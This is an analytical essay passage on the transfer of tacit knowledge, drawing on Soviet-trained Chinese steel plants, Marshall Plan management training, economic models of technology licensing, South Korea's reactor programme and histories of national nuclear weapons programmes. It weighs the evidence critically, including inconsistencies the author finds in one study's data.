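The study relies on annual reports that China's Steel Association compiled for internal government use, and it gives several reasons for trusting them. Other firms in the industry checked the reports. The reports recorded tons of steel, which state-owned buyers could check against their deliveries. After the Sino-Soviet split, the government had more reason to play down Soviet help than to exaggerate its effects. For 98 of the plants, the study also compared the reports with internal records of daily operations, and the output figures matched to within 1%. This makes copying errors unlikely, but it would not reveal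 a plant that exaggerated its output in both sets of records.

Exaggeration could explain the main result only if the trained plants exaggerated more than the others, by an amount that kept growing for decades. If every plant had overstated its output by a tenth, the percentage gaps between the groups would be the same. A subtler problem is that Soviet instructors taught statistics and quality control, so trained plants may have counted scrap and breakdowns differently afterwards. This matters less for exports, because the trade data came partly from government ministries.

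Some of the study's figures are harder to explain. A table gives the average output before the handover as about 602 million tons per plant, which is more steel than the whole world made in a year at the time and would mean about 170,000 tons per worker. A wrong unit would not affect the percentages. But the same table shows output varying by only 3 or 4% around the average within each group, while the number of employees varied by 20 to 30%. The study attributes the small variation in output to the plants' use of the same domestic machinery, but such uniformity is surprising in plants that were meant to copy 14 different Soviet ones.

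Some of the dates also conflict. According to the appendix, 89 of the 98 trained plants had finished their training when the experts left in July 1960, and the other nine had received at least 32 of the planned 36 months. Instructors who completed 36 months by then must have arrived by mid-1957. Yet the average planned arrival date for the trained group was between 1958 and 1959, and experts usually came later than planned. The team at Baotou reached China in 1958, so it could have taught there for at most about 31 months.

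The period before the handover raises a similar question. The average steel project started in 1955 and was due to receive equipment in 1957, which leaves little room for the five years of pre-handover output used to show that the plants were on the same trend. The number of observations also implies a complete 46-year record for every plant, including forty years after the handover. But the records stop in 2000, and some projects were not due to receive equipment until 1963, so their records would cover fewer than forty years after it.

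These may be mistakes in labels or definitions, and other economists can investigate them because the data and code are public. Until someone resolves them, the ranking of the three groups is safer to rely on than the exact percentages, though it too needs an independent check.

### What did the instructors add?

If the results are broadly right, the instructors did more than provide extra labour. Soviet car-making kept growing after the Americans left Gorky, and in China the trained plants' lead kept growing for decades after the last expert went home, which extra labour in the 1950s cannot explain. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, visited Anshan and said that Chinese experts were running the whole process there, while British and American experts in India never let Indians manage the most important parts. This was only a visitor's impression.

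The case that the instructors passed on tacit knowledge is much weaker. Mathematics, physics, chemistry and statistical methods are all in textbooks, even if few people at a Chinese steel plant in 1955 had read about statistical methods. The Soviet experts introduced regular sampling of the molten metal, which cut the time needed to determine its chemical composition from 50 minutes to two, so workers could correct a bad batch while they were still making it. They also had the outgoing shift inspect the machines and hand them over in good condition, so that the next shift could start at once. Both techniques take practice to do well, but they can be explained in a sentence or two.

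The instructors also worked through translators, so they must have put much of what they taught into words, though they could have demonstrated some of it without speaking. As part of their work they shared technical data and product designs, so the trained plants probably received more documents as well as more teaching. When the experts left in 1960, they took all the relevant materials with them, and the equipment-only plants lost the chance of both instruction and better documents at the same time.

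The study separates the effect of instruction from that of equipment, but it does not show how much of the benefit of instruction came from tacit knowledge rather than information that documents could have supplied. Testing that would require another group of plants with the same machines and a complete set of manuals in Chinese, but no instructors. The equipment-only plants presumably received blueprints with their machines, but their poor results are little evidence of what a good manual could have done.

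The timing of the gains gives some idea of what kind of knowledge mattered. Tricks for running a particular Soviet furnace would have lost most of their value when the furnace became obsolete, but the trained plants pulled further ahead at that point. The lasting benefit seems to have been an ability to adopt new methods, close to what Cohen and Levinthal call absorptive capacity. Part of the Soviet training encouraged plants to set up research laboratories, and the trained plants went on to teach their own engineers and technicians. This teaching mattered most during the Cultural Revolution, when most advanced education in China stopped. Some of what they taught may well have been tacit, since a habit of looking after machines is hard to learn from a book, but Chinese engineers could pass it on without further Soviet help.

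The training was probably more valuable because the recipients had little expertise to start with. In 1957 fewer than 35% of the engineering and technical staff in Chinese factories had any education beyond technical middle school. The same three years of instruction might do much less for a steelmaker whose engineers already had degrees and could get help from other firms. No plant received instructors without the new machines, so we cannot learn from the study how much the training would have achieved with the old domestic equipment.

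### Italian managers in America

An American programme in Italy made it possible to test instruction without new machines. *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli, 2019) studied the Productivity Program, which ran from 1952 to 1958 as part of the Marshall Plan. The programme paid for Italian managers to visit American firms and learn how they were run. It also helped Italian firms obtain advanced American machines through subsidised loans, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How management practices drive firms’ performance in the long run*.

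According to the online appendix, 6,065 firms in five pilot regions were eligible. An unexpected cut in the American budget then reduced the number that could take part. Giorcelli compared the firms that received help with those the cut had excluded, so the cut created a comparison group, as the fires and the split did in the Chinese study. An earlier version, *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfer*, follows the eligible firms over twenty years.

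Firms that had sent managers to America did better than the excluded firms for at least fifteen years after the programme. Firms that had received machines also improved, but their gains levelled off. Management training helped a firm more if it also had new machines, and new machines helped more if its managers had been trained. Firms chose which kind of help they wanted, and those that wanted to send managers abroad may have differed from those that wanted new machines. The budget cut is therefore better suited to measuring what each kind of help did for the firms that chose it than to ranking the two.

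In both studies, machines brought a fairly quick gain, and the gain from instruction lasted longer. The advantage from machines alone disappeared in China but levelled off in Italy. One possible reason is that Italian firms could keep buying foreign equipment, while the Chinese plants were cut off for about twenty years. The agreement between the studies is stronger evidence because one country had a market economy and the other a planned one, though Giorcelli co-wrote both studies and used similar methods.

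The recipients may have learned more similar methods than the politics would suggest. The Soviet instructors based their classes for supervisors on "scientific management", which Soviet planners had adopted from the United States in the early 1930s. Such methods can be set out in a textbook, but the Italian study did not include firms that received a textbook instead of a trip. The study does suggest that firms can make lasting gains without the supplier's engineers on site, because the Italian firms sent managers to the Americans.

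## What does it cost to pass on know-how, and how do contracts secure it?

Governments arranged the instruction in China and Italy, so the plants and firms that received it did not have to bargain with their teachers. When one company licenses a technology to another, the two must agree on how much help the supplier will give and what the buyer will pay. Economists have measured what this help costs and studied how a contract can get the supplier to give it and the buyer to pay.

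### The cost of a transfer

Economists long treated knowledge as almost free to copy. Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1962 that the cost of transmitting a body of information is "frequently very low", but he later suggested that the cost of communication strongly influences how technology spreads around the world. Teece (1977) took up that suggestion and tried to measure the cost in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*.

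Teece measured the cost of successfully transferring a manufacturing technology in 26 international projects. According to von Hippel's (1994) *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, Teece counted the cost of passing on and absorbing knowledge about organisation, operations, quality control and manufacturing procedures, but excluded knowledge embodied in machinery, blueprints and technical specifications. The transfer costs averaged 19% of a project's total cost and ranged from 2% to 59%.

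Transfers cost less when the supplier had transferred the technology before, when the technology was older, and when the recipient had more manufacturing experience. They cost more when the technology was complex or the recipient was far behind the supplier technically. A supplier repeating a transfer knows which questions to expect and has probably written down some of the answers. The effect of the recipient's experience is consistent with Cohen and Levinthal's account of absorptive capacity.

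Both sides were cooperating fully, so secrecy is not a good explanation for these costs. The average may understate the cost of transferring technology in general, since companies presumably avoided the transfers that looked most expensive.

A high transfer cost doesn't show that the knowledge was tacit. Von Hippel calls information "sticky" when it is expensive to move to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use, and he deliberately includes every cause of the expense. Information may be sticky because it is tacit, because the recipient lacks the background to use it, because its owner charges for it, or because there is a lot of it.

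His study with Marcie Tyre shows that engineers may have to travel even when the information they need is easy to write down. They examined 27 failures of machines that assembled circuit boards in factories. The engineers diagnosing the faults travelled between the factory and their development laboratory, two to three hours away by car, about twice per problem on average and as many as seven times. No single fact they needed from the factory was very expensive to send, but they couldn't tell which facts they needed until they had started working on the problem. Sending everything that might matter would have cost more than the trips.

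In that study the visiting engineers were also learning from the factory. Some knowledge about a technology doesn't exist at the handover, because people acquire it only by using the technology, so the supplier can't put it in a manual or send an engineer to teach it. Von Hippel cites a jet engine whose maintenance costs fell to 30% of their initial level after a decade, as its users learned to look after it.

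### Why know-how is hard to buy

Suppose a manufacturer licenses a supplier's patents and makes a profit of $5 million from them. If the supplier's engineers trained the manufacturer's staff, the profit would rise to $10 million. The training would cost the supplier $2 million. (The figures in this example are illustrative.) Any price for the training between $2 million and $5 million would leave both companies better off, but they may still fail to make a deal.

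The buyer can't check the quality of the training before it happens, and would struggle to prove in court afterwards that it was poor. If the buyer pays in advance, the supplier can save money by sending a junior engineer, or by telling its engineers to answer questions but volunteer nothing. If the buyer pays afterwards, it can claim the training was useless and refuse to pay, and the supplier can't take the knowledge back. Economists call this two-sided moral hazard, meaning each party can gain by doing less than it promised because nobody can verify what it did.

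Patents are easier to trade. A patent describes the invention, and its owner can go to court to stop people using it without permission. Arora (1995), in *Licensing Tacit Knowledge*, argued that a supplier and buyer can use this enforceable right to secure help that they could not enforce directly. He showed with a mathematical model that a simple contract between independent companies can be enough. A simplified version works like this:

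1. The buyer pays a deposit and receives a licence to use the patents.
2. The supplier decides whether to provide the training, and bears the cost if it does.
3. The buyer sees what training it has received and decides whether to make a final payment.
4. If the buyer does not pay, the supplier withdraws the licence, but the buyer keeps whatever it has learned.

A buyer without the licence can still earn something by working around the patents. Its profits, before any payments to the supplier, might be:

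| | With the licence | Without the licence | Value of keeping the licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer received training | $10 million | $4 million | $6 million |
| Buyer received no training | $5 million | $2 million | $3 million |

Suppose the contract sets the final payment at $5 million. A trained buyer will pay, because it would lose $6 million by giving up the licence, but an untrained buyer will refuse, because the licence is worth only $3 million to it. The supplier can spend $2 million on training and receive $5 million, or provide no training and receive nothing beyond the deposit. It will therefore provide the training, without a court having to judge the quality of the training. The buyer expects to have $5 million left after the final payment, compared with $2 million if it makes no deal, so it would pay a deposit of up to $3 million.

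In general, let V(h, p) be the buyer's profit, where h is 1 if it received help and 0 if not, and p is 1 if it keeps the patent licence and 0 if not. The final payment T rewards the supplier for helping only if:

V(0, 1) − V(0, 0) < T ≤ V(1, 1) − V(1, 0)

The payment must also exceed the cost of the help. The condition can hold only if the patents are worth more to a buyer that has had help, which is what Arora means by calling know-how and patents complements. If a trained buyer could earn $7 million without the licence, the licence would be worth $3 million with or without training, and no final payment could give the supplier a reason to train the buyer.

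The patents also need to be hard to work around. If a trained buyer could earn $9 million without the licence, it would pay at most $1 million to keep the licence, so the supplier would not spend $2 million on training. Arora therefore concluded that broader patents can make the transfer of know-how more efficient, even when they do not protect the know-how itself.

The simplified version assumes that neither side reopens the deal. Otherwise, a supplier that had provided no training might offer to accept $3 million instead of $5 million, which an untrained buyer would be willing to pay. The supplier would then do as well as if it had provided the training. Real suppliers may also keep their word to protect their reputation with other customers.

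Arora (1996), in *Contracting for tacit knowledge*, extended the argument from patents to any input that is useful alongside the know-how and easier to write an enforceable contract for. A supplier of machine parts, for example, could stop delivering them if the buyer refused to pay for training. Using data from India, he found that patents and know-how tended to be supplied together, and that requiring a buyer to purchase other inputs from the supplier may make these contracts work better. This is an argument for patents in the debate over whether they harm poorer countries, because they may help a buyer obtain knowledge that the patents do not contain.

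### What companies put in their licences

Until 1992, Spanish companies that bought foreign technology had to report the terms to the Ministry of Industry. In *Contractual Implications of International Trade in Tacit Knowledge*, Mendi (2007) analysed 165 of the 5,168 contracts reported in 1991. He had permission to copy the ministry's forms by hand for two weeks. He chose boxes of forms at random and kept the contracts that clearly involved technology and had complete records.

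Technical assistance was part of 61 of the 102 contracts that included know-how (60%), compared with 19 of the 63 that did not (30%). It was less common in contracts that included a patent (10 of 38, or 26%) than in those that did not (70 of 127, or 55%).

Mendi gives two possible reasons why know-how and assistance go together. The obvious one is that tacit knowledge passes mainly through contact. The other is that assistance reassures the buyer. Sending engineers costs the supplier money, so a supplier that commits to sending them shows that it intends to make the technology work.

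To look for evidence of the second reason, he examined how long the contracts lasted. A long contract is also a safeguard, because a company that cheats has more future business to lose. If assistance already provides a safeguard, the length of the contract should matter less. Among contracts between unrelated companies without assistance, each additional year made a contract 7.7 percentage points more likely to include know-how. Among those with assistance, the increase was 2.4 points and not statistically significant.

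This evidence is weaker than it looks. The two groups contained only 61 and 52 contracts, and the difference between the estimates could easily be due to chance, since it is about one and a half times its standard error. Mendi also acknowledges that contracts for know-how may be longer just because know-how takes longer to teach.

The contrast was clearer in the size of the buyers. Among contracts without assistance, those with larger companies were more likely to include know-how, while among contracts with assistance, those with smaller companies were more likely to include it. This may be because large companies are better able to survive being cheated. Or small companies may be unable to afford a permanent technical staff and so depend more on the supplier's, in which case the assistance makes up for their lack of absorptive capacity.

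Only 17 of the 165 Spanish contracts included both know-how and patents, when about 23 would have done so if the two were unrelated. This does not support the idea that suppliers usually secure know-how by bundling it with patents. Arora's mechanism may still operate in some industries or countries, but it can't be how most of these buyers protected themselves. Some had simpler protection because they shared an owner with the supplier. Know-how was more likely to pass between such companies, which have less reason to cheat each other.

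It is also hard to tell from the data how much of the knowledge was tacit. Mendi treats know-how as tacit because it is uncodified, but he observed only that companies reported on a form that their contracts included know-how. Some of it may have been explicit but unshared. Of the 102 contracts for know-how, 41 included no technical assistance. Those buyers may already have had the necessary skills, or they may have been buying documents they expected to be able to use.

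### Paying the inventor

When a university licenses an invention, it owns the invention and signs the contract, but the professor who made the invention usually has the know-how. That professor may prefer to start on a new problem instead of helping a company develop the old one. Licensing staff at 62 American universities estimated that 71% of the inventions they licensed needed the inventor's cooperation to succeed commercially.

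Dechenaux, Thursby and Thursby (2008) report that figure from an earlier survey in *Inventor Moral Hazard in University Licensing*. They also surveyed 112 companies that license university inventions. The companies said that academics took part in further development for 55% of inventions that were only a proof of concept, 54% of those with a laboratory prototype, and 15% of those that were ready for use or that the companies knew they could manufacture.

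This fits Teece's finding that older technology is cheaper to transfer. As an invention matures, people write more of it down and others learn how it works. But the later stages also require skills the inventor may lack, such as designing a production line. Among companies that considered academics important for development, 66% cited the academics' specialised knowledge, the most common reason given.

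The contract has to give the inventor a reason to help. Dechenaux and colleagues model the probability that development succeeds, provided the company makes its own investment, as:

probability of success = p × (1 − b × exp(−e))

Here e is the inventor's effort, b is the importance of that effort (between 0 and 1), and p is the highest probability of success that any amount of effort could achieve. If b is 1, the project can't succeed without the inventor. The effort costs the inventor exp(e), and if the project succeeds she receives a share α of the payments S that depend on success. The effort that is best for her is then:

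e = ½ × ln(p × b × α × S)

This formula leaves out any fee the company pays when it signs the licence, because the inventor gets her share of it whether or not she helps. For example, with p = 0.5, b = 1 and α = 1/3, the probability of success is 25% if S is 24 in the model's units and 37.5% if S is 96. Using an earlier model, Richard Jensen and Marie Thursby similarly showed that inventors who prefer research to development will not take part unless the contract includes royalties or a share in the company, and that they work harder when their share of the royalties is larger.

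These results concern incentives, and would be the same whether the inventor was contributing labour or explaining her notes. They also bear on which payments a company should use. A royalty on each unit sold makes the company sell less. A milestone payment, a fixed sum due when development reaches an agreed stage, avoids this problem. The companies in the survey regarded milestones as the most important payment for securing the inventor's cooperation, and did not appear to use royalties for that purpose. When the inventor's cooperation was critical, most licences also came with a separate consulting contract. Some AI companies have gone further, taking a licence and also hiring the developer's staff.

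Hegde (2014), in *Tacit Knowledge and the Structure of License Contracts*, found instead that royalty rates were higher when the inventor's tacit knowledge was more important to development. When the knowledge could be codified and specified, companies preferred fees on signing or milestone payments. He compared 505 licences for biomedical inventions that companies negotiated between 1995 and 2008 and disclosed to the American financial regulator.

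The studies may disagree because Dechenaux and colleagues asked companies which payments they considered important, while Hegde looked at what the contracts contained. His sample was also limited to biomedical deals large enough that public companies had to disclose them. Both results still suggest that companies link the inventor's income to success when they need her help.

Hegde's study is the most direct attempt to connect contract terms to tacit knowledge, but there is a competing explanation. An inventor who privately knows that her invention is good has a reason to accept a small fee on signing in return for a high royalty rate. If the inventors with the most tacit knowledge also knew the most about their inventions' value, their contracts would look the same under either explanation. Hegde tried to separate tacit knowledge from private knowledge of value by measuring each indirectly,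 but acknowledged that even the people signing the contracts observe both imperfectly. The licensing executives he interviewed also said they often set royalty rates by rules of thumb, which makes the rates a rougher guide to what the companies thought they were buying.

### South Korea's reactors

South Korea used several of these arrangements together to learn to design nuclear power stations. In 1987 its state electricity company, KEPCO, ordered two reactors for a site at Yonggwang. The American company Combustion Engineering agreed to supply the reactor design and help Korean engineers learn to produce their own. The company had good reason to accept these terms, because American utilities had stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s.

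The agreement covered documents, computer programs, training and joint design. For the joint design, Korean engineers moved to Combustion Engineering's offices in Connecticut and worked with its staff on the reactors KEPCO had ordered. Korean companies were the main contractors and the foreign suppliers worked under them, so the Koreans had to practise managing the work as well as doing it.

The Yonggwang reactors began commercial operation in 1995 and 1996. Korean organisations led the design of the next two, at Ulchin, which followed in 1998 and 1999. In 2009 a group led by KEPCO won a contract to build four larger reactors in the United Arab Emirates. Like the trained steel plants in China, the Korean recipients went on to do work that their teachers had not done for them.

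However, they did not become fully independent of the supplier. Westinghouse, another American company, later acquired Combustion Engineering's nuclear business and disputed Korea's right to export reactors based on its technology. The companies settled only in January 2025. Westinghouse could not take back what the Korean engineers had learned, but it could still contest their right to sell what they designed with it, much as the supplier in Arora's model can withdraw a patent licence.

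KEPCO's decision to pay for joint design suggests it did not expect documents and classes to be enough. Working together may have given the Korean engineers tacit knowledge, but it would also have let them find gaps in the documents while they could still ask about them, and made it harder for Combustion Engineering to withhold anything. South Korea had been operating reactors since 1978, so its engineers were also better prepared than most recipients. The Koreans received documents and teaching together, as Gorky did, so the outcome can't show what either would have achieved alone.

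## What does nuclear history show about documents, people and foreign help?

South Korea's engineers received documents and teaching together, but some countries that built nuclear weapons had much more of one than the other. Spies gave the Soviet Union American documents, but it had no contact with the laboratory that produced them. Britain had scientists who had worked on the American bomb but had left its records behind. China had Soviet advisers until 1960 and then carried on alone. Sociologists have compared these programmes to judge how much of the knowledge was tacit, and political scientists have used statistics to test whether foreign help makes a country more likely to get the bomb.

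### The case for tacit knowledge

In their 1995 article, MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that tacit knowledge is crucial to developing nuclear weapons, and that people could therefore partly lose the ability to make them. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, reprinted the full argument, which has five steps:

1. Weapons designers rely on judgement that they have not managed to write down.
2. The first weapons laboratory needed far more people and practical work than physicists who knew the theory had expected.
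3. Later programmes had to repeat much of that work, even when they had information about an existing weapon.
4. Making a weapon therefore takes tacit knowledge as well as explicit knowledge.
5. Tacit knowledge dies out if nobody practises or teaches it, so after a long enough break people would have to reinvent nuclear weapons.

The evidence about judgement comes from interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories, most at Los Alamos and Livermore in the United States. The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but insisted that the programs could not replace experience. They thought a prediction was pretty good if the test result came within 25% of it. A new designer with a suitable physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about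 fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and another estimated about seventy.

Some of these people had a reason to stress their own judgement. Governments were discussing a ban on nuclear tests, and a laboratory that could rely on its computers would have had a weaker case for testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged this. They also acknowledged that American designers worked on unusually demanding weapons, so a country that wanted a simple one might need less judgement. Better evidence comes from one designer who tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and failed. But he said the knowledge was "too dynamic", which might mean only that the book would soon have been out of date.

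The founders of Los Alamos badly underestimated the job. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. That autumn the physicist John Manley drew up plans for a laboratory of 43 people, including five secretaries. Eugene Wigner, another leading physicist, advised Edward Teller not to bother joining, because he thought the design would be easy once the materials were available. Less than three years after Manley's plan, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

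Part of the growth came from a decision to do work at Los Alamos that could have been done elsewhere, but most of it came from practical engineering problems that the physicists had not foreseen. So theory was not enough to make a weapon, but nobody in 1942 had the missing knowledge, written or unwritten. The laboratory had to discover it, and could have written much of it down afterwards. Evidence of how much stayed tacit has to come from people who started later with the laboratory's results.

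The American government set up Livermore in 1952 as a second weapons laboratory, and its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed, and its first success came in 1955. Dennis treats this as an excellent example of how little documents help people who have never built a weapon. However, Livermore had deliberately chosen designs unlike those of Los Alamos, so its staff were not trying to follow the documents. Staff at the two laboratories also disliked each other, which made it harder to ask for advice.

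MacKenzie and Spinardi noted that the first tests of the overseas nuclear programmes all seem to have succeeded, and conceded that this counts against the idea that the knowledge is strongly local. They argued that the programmes succeeded because they spent years redoing the work themselves.

### Britain, the Soviet Union and China

The Soviet programme comes closest to testing documents alone. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American bomb. It was one item in a large collection. According to *Notes on Dark Sun*, reading notes on a history by Richard Rhodes, the Soviet programme's scientific leader was reviewing about 3,000 pages of new intelligence material in September 1944. After the war, a physicist who joined the department handling these papers found about 10,000 pages in its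 safes.

Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, was working on his own design, but he and a few trusted colleagues decided that it would be safer to copy the American one. He asked for 70 people to staff a new laboratory but eventually needed many times that number. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after receiving Fuchs's description. The Americans had taken slightly less time to develop the original. Khariton later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work.

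Khariton had an interest in giving his own scientists the credit. During those four years the Soviets also had to create an atomic industry in a country devastated by war, and no manual could have supplied one. A team working from stolen papers also has good reason to repeat the calculations, because it can't ask the people who wrote them about mistakes or be sure that the papers are genuine. The repeated work may therefore reflect distrust of the documents rather than gaps in them. Western physicists had similar doubts about the Moscow measurements of sapphire.

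The Soviet scientists did lack some practical know-how, particularly about production. In 1948 General N. L. Dukhov, an experienced mechanical engineer who had never worked with the Americans, became Khariton's deputy to take charge of the engineering. The programme could fill this gap with experience from elsewhere in Soviet industry, so a recipient that lacks know-how may not need to get it from its supplier.

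Britain had more than twenty scientists at Los Alamos during the war, some in central roles. An American law of 1946 ended the collaboration, and under an earlier agreement the written records stayed in America. When Britain started its own programme in 1947, the scientists tried to reconstruct a working manual from memory. Fuchs was the most helpful, because his memory was outstanding and he had taken some papers with him. Dennis points out that Britain could consult Fuchs in person, while the Soviet Union had only the documents he gave it.

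The manual spared the British less of the work done at Los Alamos than they had hoped. The scientists could list the parts of the weapon and explain how it worked, but they had not taken part in all of the laboratory's work and often did not know how to make what they described. Planners in 1944 had expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for reactors and weapons together. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. Britain held its first test that October, five years after the programme began.

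The British lacked explicit data and people as well as tacit knowledge. They had to repeat some experiments because they had left the records of the numerical results behind, and other parts of the British government were reluctant to release skilled staff. A copy can also differ from the original because the recipient wanted something different. The final British weapon differed from the American one partly because William Penney, who led the project, changed the design after his team decided that an American operating practice was unsafe.

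Britain had more personal experience to draw on than the Soviet Union, but took a year longer to finish. Because Stalin gave his programme far more priority, this does not show that documents are better than people, but it does suggest that resources can easily outweigh the difference between them. The British case also shows that people who have worked on a project bring back mainly what they did themselves, so a recipient that relies on former participants needs enough of them to cover the whole job.

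China's programme began around 1955. In a 1957 agreement, the Soviet Union promised China a prototype bomb, but never delivered it. It did supply industrial plans and equipment, and trained thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers. The few Soviet weapons designers who came were much less forthcoming, and their Chinese colleagues remembered them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When the Soviet government recalled its experts in 1960, the two weapons designers among them left behind shredded papers that the Chinese could still read and found useful.

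China tested its first bomb in 1964, four years after the advisers left and about nine years after the programme began. MacKenzie and Spinardi relied on a history by John Lewis and Xue Litai, who described an effort involving several hundred thousand people. By their account, no member of the Chinese project had been directly involved in another country's weapons design. As in the steel industry, Soviet training gave China engineers who could continue after their teachers had gone. But the Soviet Union also supplied the plans and equipment, so we can't tell from this case how much the training contributed. The case does show that an adviser on site may teach very little if his government does not want him to.

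In all three programmes, people with information about an existing weapon still had to do a great deal of work. Some of that work probably recreated tacit knowledge. The rest replaced missing records, checked doubtful ones and built an industry. The histories do not record how much time each kind of work took.

### Could people uninvent the bomb?

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, in a limited sense, if countries stopped designing and producing them for something like two generations. Physics textbooks and many published descriptions of the weapons would survive, so people often conclude that the bomb cannot be uninvented. In their view, this overlooks tacit knowledge, which survives only as long as people keep practising it and teaching their successors. A government that wanted the weapons back would have the documents but would have to relearn the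 craft. That would resemble inventing the weapons again, and might take long enough for other countries to notice.

They gave three reasons to be cautious about this argument. A later team would know that nuclear weapons work, which the first team did not. It could draw on tacit knowledge from civil nuclear power and other military technology. It might also find a simpler route to a crude weapon than the large programmes of the past, which all aimed for something more advanced, with the possible exception of South Africa's. They therefore wanted governments to keep control of weapons materials and change what makes countries want the bomb, as well as pay attention to lost skills.

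No established nuclear power has disarmed, so nobody has tested the idea directly. The nearest evidence comes from breaks in nuclear testing. During a voluntary three-year pause that began in 1958, some senior American staff left, and the designers who remained grew more confident in their computer programs. When testing resumed, the results showed that the programs had badly underestimated one problem. A designer recalled that younger colleagues had come to believe the calculations because older colleagues were no longer there to doubt them. On this account, people may not realise that they have lost tacit knowledge.

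The United States stopped testing again in 1992, and its laboratories have tried to keep their skills alive. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2005) describes how the laboratories train a new generation of designers to look after weapons they cannot test, using simulations, laboratory experiments and old test records. The training has become longer and more formal, and designers have written down more of what they know. This codification may preserve more than MacKenzie and Spinardi expected, but without a test it is hard to tell whether the written version leaves out anything important.

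Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats lost skill as only one part of giving up nuclear weapons. He argues that a disarming country would also have to dismantle the facilities and institutions that support its weapons programme, along with the belief that the weapons are worth having. He accepts that no process could guarantee that disarmament would last, since a state that cared enough could probably rebuild regardless of time and cost. Uninvention in this sense would make rebuilding take longer but would not rule it out.

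### How high is the barrier?

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, accepts that tacit knowledge matters but disagrees about where it comes from. In *Revisiting the Uninvention Hypothesis*, he sees it as produced when groups with different training work together, rather than as something designers possess and hand down. He uses the historian Peter Galison's idea of a "trading zone", a setting in which such groups work together without sharing all of one another's knowledge. His argument reinterprets how weapons laboratories work and does not rest on comparing how fast different countries built a bomb.

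An example from MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews fits his view. American factories regularly produced parts with small scratches, and testing or discarding them all would have cost too much. They sent reports to the designers, who decided whether the damage mattered. In the late 1980s Livermore handled about 150 to 200 such reports a month for each weapon system. The factory staff knew the parts and the designers knew the weapon, so they had to work together to reach a decision. If much tacit knowledge depends on such exchanges, a country that hired a retired designer would gain less than it hoped, because the people he used to consult would still be in his own country. But a country that got its own laboratories and factories working together would produce tacit knowledge of its own.

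Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist who had advised the US State Department on nonproliferation, argued that lack of know-how is a much lower barrier than governments think. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examined the history of the gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium, in twenty countries. Nextgov (2014), in *Expert: Curbing Tech Transfers Isn't Stopping Nuclear Proliferation*, reported his conclusion that 14 countries had acquired the technology with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". Many developing countries could arguably now find such resources themselves, because the machines have changed little since the 1960s while engineering skill and manufacturing tools have improved almost everywhere. In Kemp's view, access to foreign technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. According to MIT News, he also found that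 existing controls would not have stopped past programmes from developing the centrifuge.

Kemp's history covers more countries than MacKenzie and Spinardi's, and it describes what small teams did without much outside help. But a country that can enrich uranium may still find the rest of a weapons programme hard. Some countries also had more trouble than his conclusion suggests. Iraq spent ten years and a lot of money on several enrichment methods and still had no weapon in 1991. In Iran, machines kept breaking until the engineers traced the fault to a mistake in assembly. Carrigan thinks they lost a number of machines and probably weeks of work. They would have avoided these losses if they had known the right precaution beforehand, but they did find it by trial and error.

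Kemp's account and MacKenzie and Spinardi's can both be right that such skills exist and that people can recreate them. They differ over how long recreating them takes and how many countries can do it. Dennis's middle position fits the evidence reasonably well. A country without the tacit knowledge can still succeed, but it will probably fail more often early on, spend more and take longer.

At the end of the Cold War, the American government feared that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would work for hostile states, so it paid for projects to keep them at home. Carrigan observes that the mass departure never happened, although Libya, North Korea and Pakistan were running nuclear programmes at the time. Successful programmes almost never recruited foreigners for important work. They sent their own young scientists abroad, usually for training in civil nuclear technology, and then brought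 them home.

Carrigan's main example is South Africa. Waldo Stumpf, who later headed its Atomic Energy Board, worked on a German reactor programme at Karlsruhe, and five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. She wanted export controls to focus more on such training. Her evidence is suggestive at best, since many countries that never sought weapons also sent students to foreign laboratories. But like the Italian productivity programme, it suggests that know-how can move without the supplier sending engineers.

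### Does foreign help lead to nuclear weapons?

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, used data from 1945 to 2000 to test whether states that receive "sensitive nuclear assistance" are more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Such assistance means another state's help with the weapons themselves or with the plants that make the material for them, and it excludes ordinary civil cooperation. Of the nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons in those years, three (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received such help. Kroenig combined case studies with a statistical analysis that accounted for other factors, including a country's industrial capacity and its motives for getting the bomb. He found that both assistance and industrial development above a certain level made acquisition more likely.

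He suggested four ways help might work. A supplier can provide a design that is known to work. It can save the recipient trial and error by building plants or sharing its tacit knowledge. It can reduce the cost. And it can bring the recipient close to a weapon before other governments have time to object. Only the second involves tacit knowledge, and the fourth does not involve knowledge at all.

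Israel received nearly every sort of help at once. According to Kroenig, France built it major facilities, gave it a weapon design, trained its scientists in France and let Israeli observers attend French tests. Israel had a small research programme in 1958 and a weapon by 1967. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and then China for help, got none from either, and never built a weapon. Foreign help may not explain all of this difference, because the two countries also differed in their scientific and industrial strength and in how badly their governments wanted the bomb.

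In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann studied a much broader kind of help, provided under agreements between countries to cooperate on civil nuclear technology such as research reactors, power stations and training. He found that countries receiving civil help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to acquire weapons, especially if they faced a security threat afterwards. On this view, a country may accept help for peaceful reasons and be tempted to build weapons later, once it has trained engineers and feels threatened.

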